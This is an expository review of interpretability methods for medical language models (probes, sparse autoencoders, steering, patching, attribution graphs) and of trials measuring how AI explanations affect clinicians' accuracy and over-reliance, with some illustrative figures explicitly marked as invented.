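Each layer of an LLM has several attention heads. Each head gives every available token a weight that sets how much the head draws on it, and the weights add up to 1. A vendor could colour the patient's record by these weights, and the words "knee replacement" might appear bright red. The colour would show where a head took information from, but not what it took or whether later layers used it.

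Jain and Wallace's *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019) found that very different attention weights could often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* (2019), argued that the existence of such alternatives does not make a trained model's own weights meaningless. Both papers studied models much smaller than today's LLMs. An LLM has hundreds of attention heads or more, so a single coloured attention map also depends on how the vendor combined them.

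SHAP scores parts of the input instead. It gives each finding a share of the output by averaging what the finding adds over every order in which the findings could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of findings, S runs over every set of findings that leaves out finding i, and f(S) is the model's output when it receives only the findings in S.

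The invented deletion results for the embolism agent show how this works. With the rest of the record in place, the agent recommended a CT in 30% of runs without the operation and the low oxygen, 84% with the operation alone, 86% with the low oxygen alone, and 90% with both. The operation adds 54 points when added first and 4 when added second, so its share is the average, 29. The low oxygen adds 56 or 6, so its share is 31. The two shares add up to the full 60-point difference, so SHAP handles redundancy much better than single deletions, which showed effects of only 4 and 6 points.

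The main difficulty is the number of combinations. Twenty findings form more than a million sets, so software tests only a sample of them. It also often fills in missing findings as though they were independent of the others, which can create an impossible patient, such as one with normal oxygen and blue lips. If the software actually reruns the model, the scores are causal evidence about the input, but like deletions, they do not show why a finding mattered.

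### Reading a concept with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a model's activations. A researcher collects the activations h for many cases, labels each case as an emergency or not, and fits weights w and a constant b:

P(emergency) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen emergency scores higher than a randomly chosen non-emergency. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

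In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, as it processed 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard. The best probe distinguished the hazardous messages from the others with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the hazards (45%). The paper describes this as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

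That figure is too large. It subtracts a detection rate from an AUC, which is a different measure. Basu and colleagues also used keywords to decide whether a reply flagged a hazard, and a refined keyword search raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished the two sources would have an AUC of about 0.83, so part of the separation may reflect writing style.

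In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) asked II-Medical-8B, a model fine-tuned for medicine, to sort discharge notes into 17 disease groups. The model gave the same answer letter for about 98% of the notes and was right 6.2% of the time, barely above chance. Yet its activations separated the groups more strongly than those of any other model they tested, so the information was present but had almost no effect on its answers.

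This can happen because a model represents much of what it processes, including details that do not affect a particular answer. In the invented case, a probe would probably detect the knee operation in the activations, since the record mentions it. But the agent still recommended the CT when the auditor deleted the operation from the record, so it would be wrong to infer from the probe's result that the operation was why the agent recommended the scan.

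### Splitting activations into features

A probe can find only a concept that someone has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidates without labels. It learns a large set of directions, so that it can rebuild any activation vector h from a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and each f is its strength. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most strengths at zero. Researchers then collect passages in which a feature is strongly active and try to name what the passages have in common.

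*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. The SAE had 16,384 features, of which an average of 256 were active for each token. For each feature, GPT-4o read 50 examples and described the pattern. An LLM then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active in each of up to 200 new examples.

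Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Another 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the level of guessing. The high-scoring features included chest tube placement or removal, a twisted or calcified aorta, and the use of "however" to introduce a possible problem. Several had nearly the same description. MAIRA-2 processes both images and text, but GPT-4o received only text, so it could easily have missed a feature that depends on something visible in the image but not mentioned in the text.

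*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to the image part of MedCLIP, a model that matches chest X-rays with reports. It found 21 features whose descriptions identified matching images with at least about 70% accuracy, where chance is 50%, compared with only two among the original activations. But the same model, MedGemma, both wrote and tested the descriptions, and Renzulli and colleagues say medical experts still need to check them.

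Even a well-tested feature name establishes only that the feature correlates with the finding it is named after. A feature called "pleural effusion" is active when an effusion is present, but the model may write the same report with that feature turned off.

### Steering and removal

To test whether a feature matters, researchers have to change it. In steering, they add a direction v of length 1 to the activations, multiplied by a strength α. In removal, they subtract whatever part of the activations lies along v:

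steering: h′ = h + αv

removal: h′ = h − (h·v)v

They can also use activation patching, which copies activations from another run, as in the study of how a model decides to cite. Any large enough change can alter an output, so each test needs a comparison with a change of the same size in a random direction. Adding a concept shows that the model can respond to it, but removing it from an otherwise unaltered run more directly tests whether the decision depended on it, although redundancy can hide an effect here too.

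Basu and colleagues tried to make models catch the hazards they had missed. The table shows four of their attempts, one on Steerling-8B, a model built around named medical concepts, and three on Qwen.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Fixing 20 SAE features at a set strength | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
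| Strong patching along a correction direction | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Strong steering from missed towards caught hazards | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling result was no better than suppressing random concepts. The steering in the last row helped, but left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues suggest that steering a model's representations has fundamental limitations.

The SAE result is weak evidence for this. The SAE was trained on only 400 cases and used an average of 1,455 features per token, which is hardly sparse. The random control also changed nothing, so the intervention may have been too weak to affect any output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had this problem when they took a steering strength that had worked on a Qwen model and used it on a Gemma model with much larger activations. It changed 13 of 1,624 answers, while a random direction changed 12. A strength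 scaled to the Gemma model changed 118. A failed steering test therefore means little unless the researchers also report how many outputs changed.

### Why the answer format changed the triage

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these methods. In an earlier benchmark, an AI system recommended too low a level of care in 51.6% of emergency cases. The benchmark used multiple-choice questions, and models could perform differently on the same cases when they answered in their own words. The researchers looked for the source of that difference in three small open models, using 60 cases and four levels of care.

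The format affected the models differently. Gemma 3 4B was right in 55.0% of cases when it chose a letter and 71.7% when it wrote freely. Gemma 3 12B did better with letters, at 81.7% against 71.7%. Probes on the case text predicted whether a case needed emergency care with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. Just before the answer letter, the AUC was 0.87 for the smaller Gemma model, 0.84 for the larger one, and only 0.53 for Qwen3-8B. The medical features the researchers had identified were inactive at that point in all 60 cases.

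In the two Gemma models, features most active on the multiple-choice instructions made up over 91% of the direct contributions to the answer letters. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also used a natural-language autoencoder, a recent tool that turns activations into written descriptions. For Gemma 3 12B, the descriptions of the case text were mainly about medicine, while the descriptions of the point just before the answer were mainly about the question format. These descriptions are generated text, so they too could be plausible without being faithful.

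The findings suggest that the format matters when the model selects an answer, rather than when it processes the case. Part of this was inevitable, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge, because the models process text from left to right and the multiple-choice instructions came after the case. Urgency may still have influenced the answer despite the low AUC just before it. Qwen chose an acceptable letter in 45 of the 60 cases, so information about urgency presumably reached its answer by a route that the probe missed.

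When the researchers removed or steered the features most closely tied to the format in Gemma 3 4B, at most two of 60 answers changed. They therefore treat such features as a way to interpret the model rather than control it. They learned more about this model by changing the prompt. Rearranging which letter stood for which answer raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its free-text result. Anyone with access to the model's answers could have run this test.

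### Sex and race in the activations

Patching has worked better for patients' sex. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to invent patients with particular diseases. It made 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients female, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. The researchers took the activations for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied them into a middle layer at the name of the disease. When the copied activations were scaled to at least double their strength, every invented patient was male, with little effect on the quality of the text.

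Race was more spread out. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better than patching one, but still changed race less reliably than sex.

Ahsan and colleagues then used patching on a clinical question. They took 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by women with anxiety, replaced words such as "she" with neutral ones, and asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model's answer was yes 3.5 percentage points more often after they patched in "Female" than after "Male", and 8.25 points more often for "Black" than for "White". The race result varied between prompts, with a spread of 5.8 points.

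Stating the patient's sex in the prompt, instead of patching, produced almost the same difference, 3.6 points. A hospital that wants to measure the effect of sex could therefore edit the record, as in the tests of demographic influence on outputs. Patching may be more useful for race, because notes can contain indirect clues that remain after someone deletes the label. But the experiment added a demographic signal to a neutral summary, so it shows that the model would respond to that signal but doesn't measure how much the signal influenced its answer about a real patient.

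### Seventeen disease chapters

Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked for broader medical concepts in 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They used discharge notes from a Boston hospital, where trained coders had assigned each stay a code from ICD-9, a standard classification of diseases. They labelled each note with the chapter of its main code, such as circulatory or respiratory disease, which gave them 8,617 notes in 17 chapters without any new annotation. They used half the notes to find each concept and the other half to test it.

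For a chapter C, they calculated a direction from the features of an SAE:

v_C = W_dec × (average z for notes in C − average z for all other notes)

Here z is the list of feature strengths for a note, and W_dec converts features back into the model's activations. If a feature's average strength is 3 in circulatory notes and 1 in the others, its direction is multiplied by 2, the difference between the two averages, and added to the circulatory concept.

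The best single feature for each chapter separated its notes from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family. An ordinary probe reached 0.90 to 0.93 on 10 of the 11 models. The notes contained the discharge diagnosis, so the features could have been responding to what the doctor had already written. A diagnosis alone activated only 2.0 to 2.7 of a chapter's ten best features in the Qwen family, which suggests that they respond to more than the name of the disease. However, a short phrase also gives features fewer chances to activate.

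The causal test had the models choose the right chapter from 17 lettered options. The researchers added the direction for the correct chapter just before the answer and measured how much the probability of the correct letter changed. They planned four controls:

1. Shuffle the chapter labels before calculating the direction.
2. Add the direction for a different chapter.
3. Add a random direction of the same size.
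4. Add the direction that most directly raises the probability of the correct letter, without going through a medical concept.

In the Qwen family, the correct letter became 4.1 to 7.8 percentage points more likely. For Qwen3-8B-Base, its probability rose from 37.6% to 44.5%, a rise about 4.4 points larger than random directions produced. Pushing in the opposite direction made the correct letter less likely. The fourth control did not reproduce the effect.

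Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all 11 models causally use these concepts, but their evidence for Gemma is much weaker. Gemma's gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points, and two of the six confidence intervals include zero. In two models, the chapter direction did no better than a random one. They attribute one of these failures to an SAE borrowed from a related model.

The printed prompt also pairs chapter names with the wrong codes from the seventh option onwards. For example, it pairs circulatory disease with 460–519, the respiratory range. If the models received this prompt, some of their wrong answers may be due to these mismatches.

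The study provides evidence that a readable concept may have little influence. The chapters were about equally readable at almost every layer, but the effect of the same intervention varied greatly between layers. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the results of the weakest and strongest versions of the intervention differed by 28.3 points at some layers and 2.2 at others.

### From a chapter to one patient

In a more realistic test, three models wrote their own diagnoses for 1,624 notes while the researchers steered them towards the correct chapter. Steering produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. In the best result, it changed 136 answers, with a net gain of 38 correct diagnoses. Steering towards the wrong chapter made the models' diagnoses less accurate.

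Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that a hospital could choose the chapter from the department that uses the system, but this could steer the model away from the right diagnosis. In the embolism case, the patient is recovering from a knee replacement, so choosing by her ward would give the musculoskeletal chapter, while pulmonary embolism is in the circulatory chapter. The experiment avoided this problem by using the correct chapter, which nobody knows for certain until the work-up is over.

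A strong circulatory signal would also explain little about her case. Heart failure is in the same chapter as embolism, so the signal could not show why the model favored embolism over heart failure. It would not identify the finding that produced it, which could as easily be the surgeon's note as the low oxygen. And it concerns a category of disease, while the doctor wants to know why the agent chose a CT over antibiotics.

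The researchers also tested whether the strength of a concept's signal predicts which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered 38 orthopaedic questions in three versions, under different role instructions. A senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared the answers without knowing which was which. As the researchers had predicted, the raters preferred the answer with the stronger musculoskeletal signal in 55.7% of the judgements that were not ties, but this is compatible with chance (p = 0.13). They preferred it in 66% of judgements in the half with the largest differences in signal, and in 76% (38 of 50) in the top quarter.

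The 76% is interesting but preliminary. The paper's analysis plan includes overall agreement but not a breakdown by the size of the difference. The 50 judgements are not independent, because the two raters assessed the same pairs of answers. A clinician's preference for an answer measures how good it seems, not whether the concept determined what the model wrote.

### A diagnosis the model did not write down

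Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced a single medical answer in much finer detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain under her right ribs, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and had it choose one other symptom to ask about. The model's likely answers included visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. That diagnosis appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

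The researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features contributed to one another and to a single output. Features for the pregnancy and the symptoms contributed to features for pre-eclampsia, which contributed to features for its other signs and then to the answer. The graph also included weaker features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which fits those disorders better.

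Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to explaining a single clinical decision through the model's internal workings. It identifies an intermediate diagnosis that the model did not write down, and an intervention provides evidence that this diagnosis played a role in the decision. But this is a single chosen example, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

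The graph also describes a substitute for the model. As *Circuit Tracing* explains, researchers replace parts of the original model with more readable components trained to approximate them, then trace the replacement. They therefore have to test their findings on the original model. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what passed from the symptoms to the diagnosis but not why the model attended to those symptoms.

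### Simpler methods and the case for SAEs

Several studies question whether SAEs are worth the effort. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues' summary, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary probes outperform probes built on SAE features. *AxBench* (2025) found that SAEs were worse than prompts at steering models and worse than simply subtracting average activations at detecting concepts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites evidence that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. An auditor who repeated the training could therefore get a different list of "reasons" for the same decision.

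O'Neill and colleagues argue that part of the problem is the training text, because an SAE trained on all kinds of text uses much of its capacity on common general patterns. They trained theirs only on medical text, about 195,000 questions and answers, and it accounted for 15 to 20% more of the variation in activations than general-purpose SAEs of the same size. Training on medical text is a plausible remedy for missing medical concepts, but more accurate reconstruction does not show that the features influence the model's answers.

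Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that their SAE direction raised the probability of the correct answer letter by up to 3.8 points on Qwen3-8B-Base, while a direction from simple averages raised it by only 0.3. The SAE direction also did better on two other models. However, a one-line instruction assigning the model the matching specialty raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points across ten models. Accuracy and probability are different measures, but a hospital that only wants better answers should try the instruction first.

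*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible. By that standard, a probe can be useful even if the model does not use the concept the probe detects. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent alarm that sends possible missed hazards to a person. The hospital would have to validate the alarm on its own patients, and the alarm would not explain the model's answer. SAEs are more promising for developers who do not yet know what to look for. They might reveal, for example, an unexpected feature for one hospital's note template. Developers would still need an intervention to show that the feature affects the model's answer.

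### Using these methods on an agent

The first obstacle is access. Ahsan and colleagues studied OLMo because GPT-4's internals are closed. The company that owns a closed model can run these tests, but outsiders can only study an open model and hope the result carries over. Most of the medical studies here used models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

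Labeling features also takes a lot of computation. Bouzid and colleagues had LLMs read about 4 million examples, up to 250 for each of 16,299 features, to label one layer of one model. They chose a smaller SAE than the most accurate one partly to limit this computation. Hospital codes provide labels without this step, but only for categories that coders already record. For example, no billing code records that an agent copied the surgeon's opinion. If the vendor updates the model, researchers also have to check whether the old features still apply.

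Reading a known feature adds little computation to a case, but testing its influence on the decision requires many runs. Suppose an auditor compares the unaltered agent with one steered along the concept and four steered along random directions, running each 50 times. That takes 300 runs for one decision, before trying other layers or steering strengths.

The studies reported here applied internal methods to single answers or continuous pieces of text, and none applied them to a complete clinical agent run with its long sequence of tool calls. An attribution graph explains one output token at a time. If such graphs succeed for a quarter of decisions, and each success is independent of the others, an auditor would have less than a 2% chance of explaining all three of the embolism agent's main choices, which were to request the X-ray, to order the CT and to stop.

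Agents work in steps, which makes the task somewhat easier. In a simple loop, a good run log stores everything that one step passes to the next, so an auditor can replay the run to find the step where the recommendation changed and examine the activations only at that step. In the embolism case, a researcher with an open model could run the CT decision with and without the surgeon's note, then copy activations between the two runs to find where the note takes effect. A developer could use the result to look for the same influence in other cases, but the ward doctor would learn little more from it than from rerunning the decision without the note.

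## Testing what explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A faithful explanation does not guarantee a good decision by the doctor who reads it. She may learn exactly why the agent chose a CT and still agree too quickly, or an inaccurate explanation may remind her of a finding she had overlooked. Researchers have to show explanations to clinicians and record their decisions to find out what effect the explanations have, and the answer depends on which outcome they record.

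### Trust, accuracy, over-reliance and time

Researchers usually measure trust by asking clinicians how willing they are to rely on the system. Diagnostic accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. The over-reliance rate is the share of the system's wrong recommendations that clinicians follow. Time is how long a clinician spends on a case, including reading the explanation.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses the term "cognitive deference" for trusting an AI recommendation over one's own judgement. Such deference can be reasonable if the advice is good and the clinician has sound reasons to accept it. A study therefore has to measure separately how often clinicians follow correct and incorrect advice.

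In the invented results below, doctors decide 100 cases with an agent that is right in 80 of them. The first number in each cell is for doctors who see only the recommendation, and the second is for a similar group who also see a fluent explanation.

| | Followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80 cases) | 70 → 74 | 10 → 6 |
| Advice wrong (20 cases) | 6 → 14 | 14 → 6 |

With the explanation, doctors follow the agent in 88 cases instead of 76, and they would probably report more trust in a survey. But correct decisions fall from 84 to 80, if doctors decide correctly when they reject wrong advice and incorrectly when they reject right advice. Over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that doctors follow, rises from 30% to 70%.

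The overall result also depends on how often the agent is right:

change in accuracy = a × G − (1 − a) × L

Here a is the share of cases in which the agent's advice is right, G is the gain in doctors' accuracy in those cases, and L is the loss in the other cases. In the table, a is 0.8, G is 5 points and L is 40 points, so overall accuracy changes by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 40 = −4 points. If the agent were right in 95% of cases, the same explanation would raise accuracy by almost 3 points, although doctors would still follow 70% of the agent's wrong advice. This harm is easy to miss in a trial with few wrong recommendations.

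### Trials that measured trust

In May 2026, Adams, Marx and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of their trust in AI treatment recommendations. Atomic fact-checking, which links each claim in an answer to a guideline passage, raised the share of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. Its effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.94, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of making the system transparent.

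The abstract reports only trust ratings, not whether clinicians followed wrong recommendations. This matters because the fact-checker that Vladika and colleagues tested found only about half the false facts. If trust rises as much for answers with undetected errors as for correct ones, fact-checking could increase over-reliance. A hospital considering such a display should ask for trust ratings split by whether the recommendation was right, and for data on what clinicians decided.

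The evidence on source previews has a similar gap. *Enhancing clinicians’ trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl, Hetz and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a urology chatbot that shows references and previews of the source text in its answers. Thirty urologists assessed both over ten rounds of urological cancer cases. They judged 73% of UroBot's recommendations correct, against 50% of ChatGPT's, and found UroBot's sources verifiable in 84% of cases, against 35% for ChatGPT. They also preferred UroBot for trust.

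This preference may have been justified, since UroBot's answers were better. But UroBot also retrieved guidelines before answering, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the previews from that of better recommendations. To test the previews, researchers would have to show identical answers with and without them. The reported outcomes also do not include how often urologists accepted wrong advice.

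*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* compares trust with accuracy. Besides judging the reasoning, three physicians ranked the final answers of three systems by how willing they were to adopt them. The agent was right in 110 of the 315 cases (34.9%). The physicians ranked its answer first in 105 of those cases, and in 49 of the 205 cases where it was wrong (23.9%). The paper calls ranking a wrong answer first over-reliance, and reports a rate of 27.4% for the same model without tools.

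That label is questionable because the physicians had to rank one answer first in every case, even if all three were wrong, so a first place may have meant only that the other two looked worse. They also made no decisions about patients. The study is more informative about what makes physicians trust an agent's reasoning. In 44.9% of the cases where they preferred the agent's reasoning, the main reason was that it cited literature or guidelines. A clinical calculator was the main reason in only 4.2%.

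Perceived quality can also fail to reflect differences between strong models. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked 37 participants with different levels of expertise to evaluate case analyses by physicians and LLMs. The models' perceived capability rose with their benchmark scores, but by less and less as the scores increased.

### The radiology experiment

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) measured decisions directly in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed a diagnosis for each, with no answer options to choose from.

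A control group of 24 radiologists had no AI support. Another 24 saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, 30 saw its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and 23 saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors. The last two columns of the table show how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice. Each pair of figures gives the rate for cases with a correct explanation and for cases with an incorrect one.

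| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control, in points (95% interval) | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 90.1% / 81.2% | 25.0% / 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 87.7% / 75.0% | 63.3% / 80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8% / 94.0% | no cases / 30.4% |

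The step-by-step group also did better than the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points and the five-diagnosis group by 9.7 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The last column does not support this conclusion very well. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning matched a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Only those who saw the list of five diagnoses differed. The list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and most of their answers in those cases matched it, even though the right diagnosis was second in three of the seven. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list may stop doctors from considering diagnoses that are not on it. That would explain why the radiologists missed unlisted diagnoses, but not why they preferred the first one listed.

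Part of the step-by-step group's advantage came from better advice. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in one more of the 20 cases than with the single-diagnosis format, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, the step-by-step group remained significantly ahead of the other two AI groups. They then kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy in these cases was 77.6% for the control group, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list, and they found no significant effect of step-by-step explanations.

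The matched comparison is fairer but small. Its percentages are consistent with a total of eight cases, and accuracy above 90% would be unlikely if GPT-4 had been wrong in many of them. The comparison therefore provides little evidence on whether explanations help doctors catch errors. Spitzer and colleagues add that matching removes the cases where AI support may have made the most difference.

Radiologists' adherence to the advice depended little on whether the explanation was correct. When the explanation was incorrect, they were somewhat less likely to match a correct diagnosis in two formats and slightly more likely in the third. When the diagnosis was wrong, they matched it more often if the explanation was wrong too. These comparisons involve different cases, some of which may have been harder. Still, radiologists who checked the reasoning carefully should have rejected more of the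 advice that came with a faulty explanation.

A match does not prove that GPT-4 influenced the answer, because a radiologist could make the same mistake alone, and the experiment did not record what each radiologist thought before seeing the advice. GPT-4, in a version from early 2024, was also more accurate by itself than any of the four groups. When a model outperforms its users, a format that makes them follow it more often can raise their accuracy without improving their judgement. The groups rated the AI's helpfulness about equally, so a survey would not have identified the format with the best results.

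### Physicians who received wrong advice

Some trials deliberately add errors to an AI's suggestions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked on six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, which were error-free for one group and contained clinically significant errors for the other. The group given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the course evidently did not protect them fully. Because only about 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger.

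Showing the reasoning after a bad answer may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians made several attempts at diagnosing each case and saw more of the LLM's output each time. When the LLM's response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the chain of thought before the third attempt did not reduce this effect. The estimates are very imprecise, with odds ratios of 46 and 54 and upper limits above 5,000. The physicians also tended to rate biased responses as neutral or negative, which suggests that doctors can sense that advice is poor without improving on it.

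In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested their system, CORA, with 46 physicians from 21 countries. CORA plans its searches of guidelines and textbooks, judges whether the results are sufficient, and searches again if they are not. Each physician first answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers with the sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answers.

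Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Readers can also use the published counts to calculate what happened when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians correct before seeing CORA | 73% | 52% |
| Physicians correct afterwards | 90% | 34% |

The physicians gained 16 points when CORA was right and lost 18 when it was wrong. Since CORA was right 87.5% of the time, the overall effect was strongly positive. But an average gain is an easy test to pass, because any system that was right more than about 53% of the time would have produced one if the physicians had responded to it in the same way.

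Chanda and colleagues use two measures that cover only cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. When the physician was wrong, they switched to CORA's right answer in 64.3% of cases (110 of 171). When CORA was wrong, the physician kept their right answer in 64.6% of cases (31 of 48). Ideally, both figures would be 100%.

Physicians' decisions depended heavily on whether they thought the sources supported CORA's answer. When they thought no source supported a wrong answer from CORA, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in 8 of 23. They also accepted correct advice more often when they judged a source supportive (76.9% compared with 34.0%).

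These results do not prove that the sources changed physicians' minds. Physicians rated the sources after seeing the answer, so those who already doubted their own view may have been more likely both to rate a source as supportive and to change their answer. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary citation support experimentally and that 48 decisions is a small sample. They also had no comparison group that only reconsidered its answers. The counts imply that in six cases physicians abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given, so wrong advice did not cause all the changes.

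Chanda and colleagues say that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. This seems too strong, since a guideline can support a treatment that is right for most patients but wrong for the patient in question. The physicians may sometimes have read the passage correctly but misjudged whether it applied to the patient.

Some physicians resist wrong advice much better. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians on skin diagnosis. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. The displays showed a prediction with its confidence alone, similar images, a heat map or an LLM-written explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

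*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that LLM explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, though medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. One possible reason for the difference from CORA is that the physicians could check an explanation directly against the photograph.

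Even experienced doctors can be misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave readers a reason to trust the system before the errors began. Hospital clinicians could similarly come to trust an agent that does well in its first weeks of use, and then follow its later errors.

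Clinicians also catch many LLM errors that researchers did not plant. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of Google's medical model AMIE, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists' assessments had fewer errors overall when they used AMIE. They also noted that AMIE corrected itself when they asked about a hallucination. This is useful only if AMIE also keeps its correct answers when questioned in the same way, and the hint tests give reason to doubt that LLMs reliably do.

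### Supervising an agent while it works

Clinicians did not oversee an agent while it chose its steps in any of these trials. CORA finished searching before the physicians saw anything, and the physicians in the study of agentic reasoning read completed transcripts, so neither group could intervene.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to testing a clinical agent. In this randomised simulation, an AI system made spoken suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses, and the results included a sign of over-reliance. But the physician still controlled the consultation, whereas a clinical agent chooses its own questions and tests.

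Studies in real clinics also show that doctors don't always get to see the output. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE talked to patients before their urgent-care appointments. In 16 of 60 surveys, the physician reported having had no chance to review its transcript or summary beforehand. In 33 of the other 44, the physician called the output helpful. Explanations will have a smaller effect when doctors can't review them in about a quarter of cases than in an experiment where everyone had to read them.

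*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied an LLM's assessments. A classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's material from those of doctors who had not (F1 score 0.57, P = 0.81), which suggests that doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale. The test would not reveal a few serious errors that doctors had accepted, and it provides no evidence that the material improved their decisions.

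To test how well doctors supervise an agent, a hospital could plant an error partway through a simulated work-up. In the embolism case, the agent might read last year's oxygen level as today's and drop embolism from its list. One group of doctors would see only the final recommendation, another would watch the run log as it grew, and a third would have to approve certain steps. The hospital would count how often each group caught the error and how many more steps the agent took before they did. It would also run error-free work-ups to count needless interruptions.

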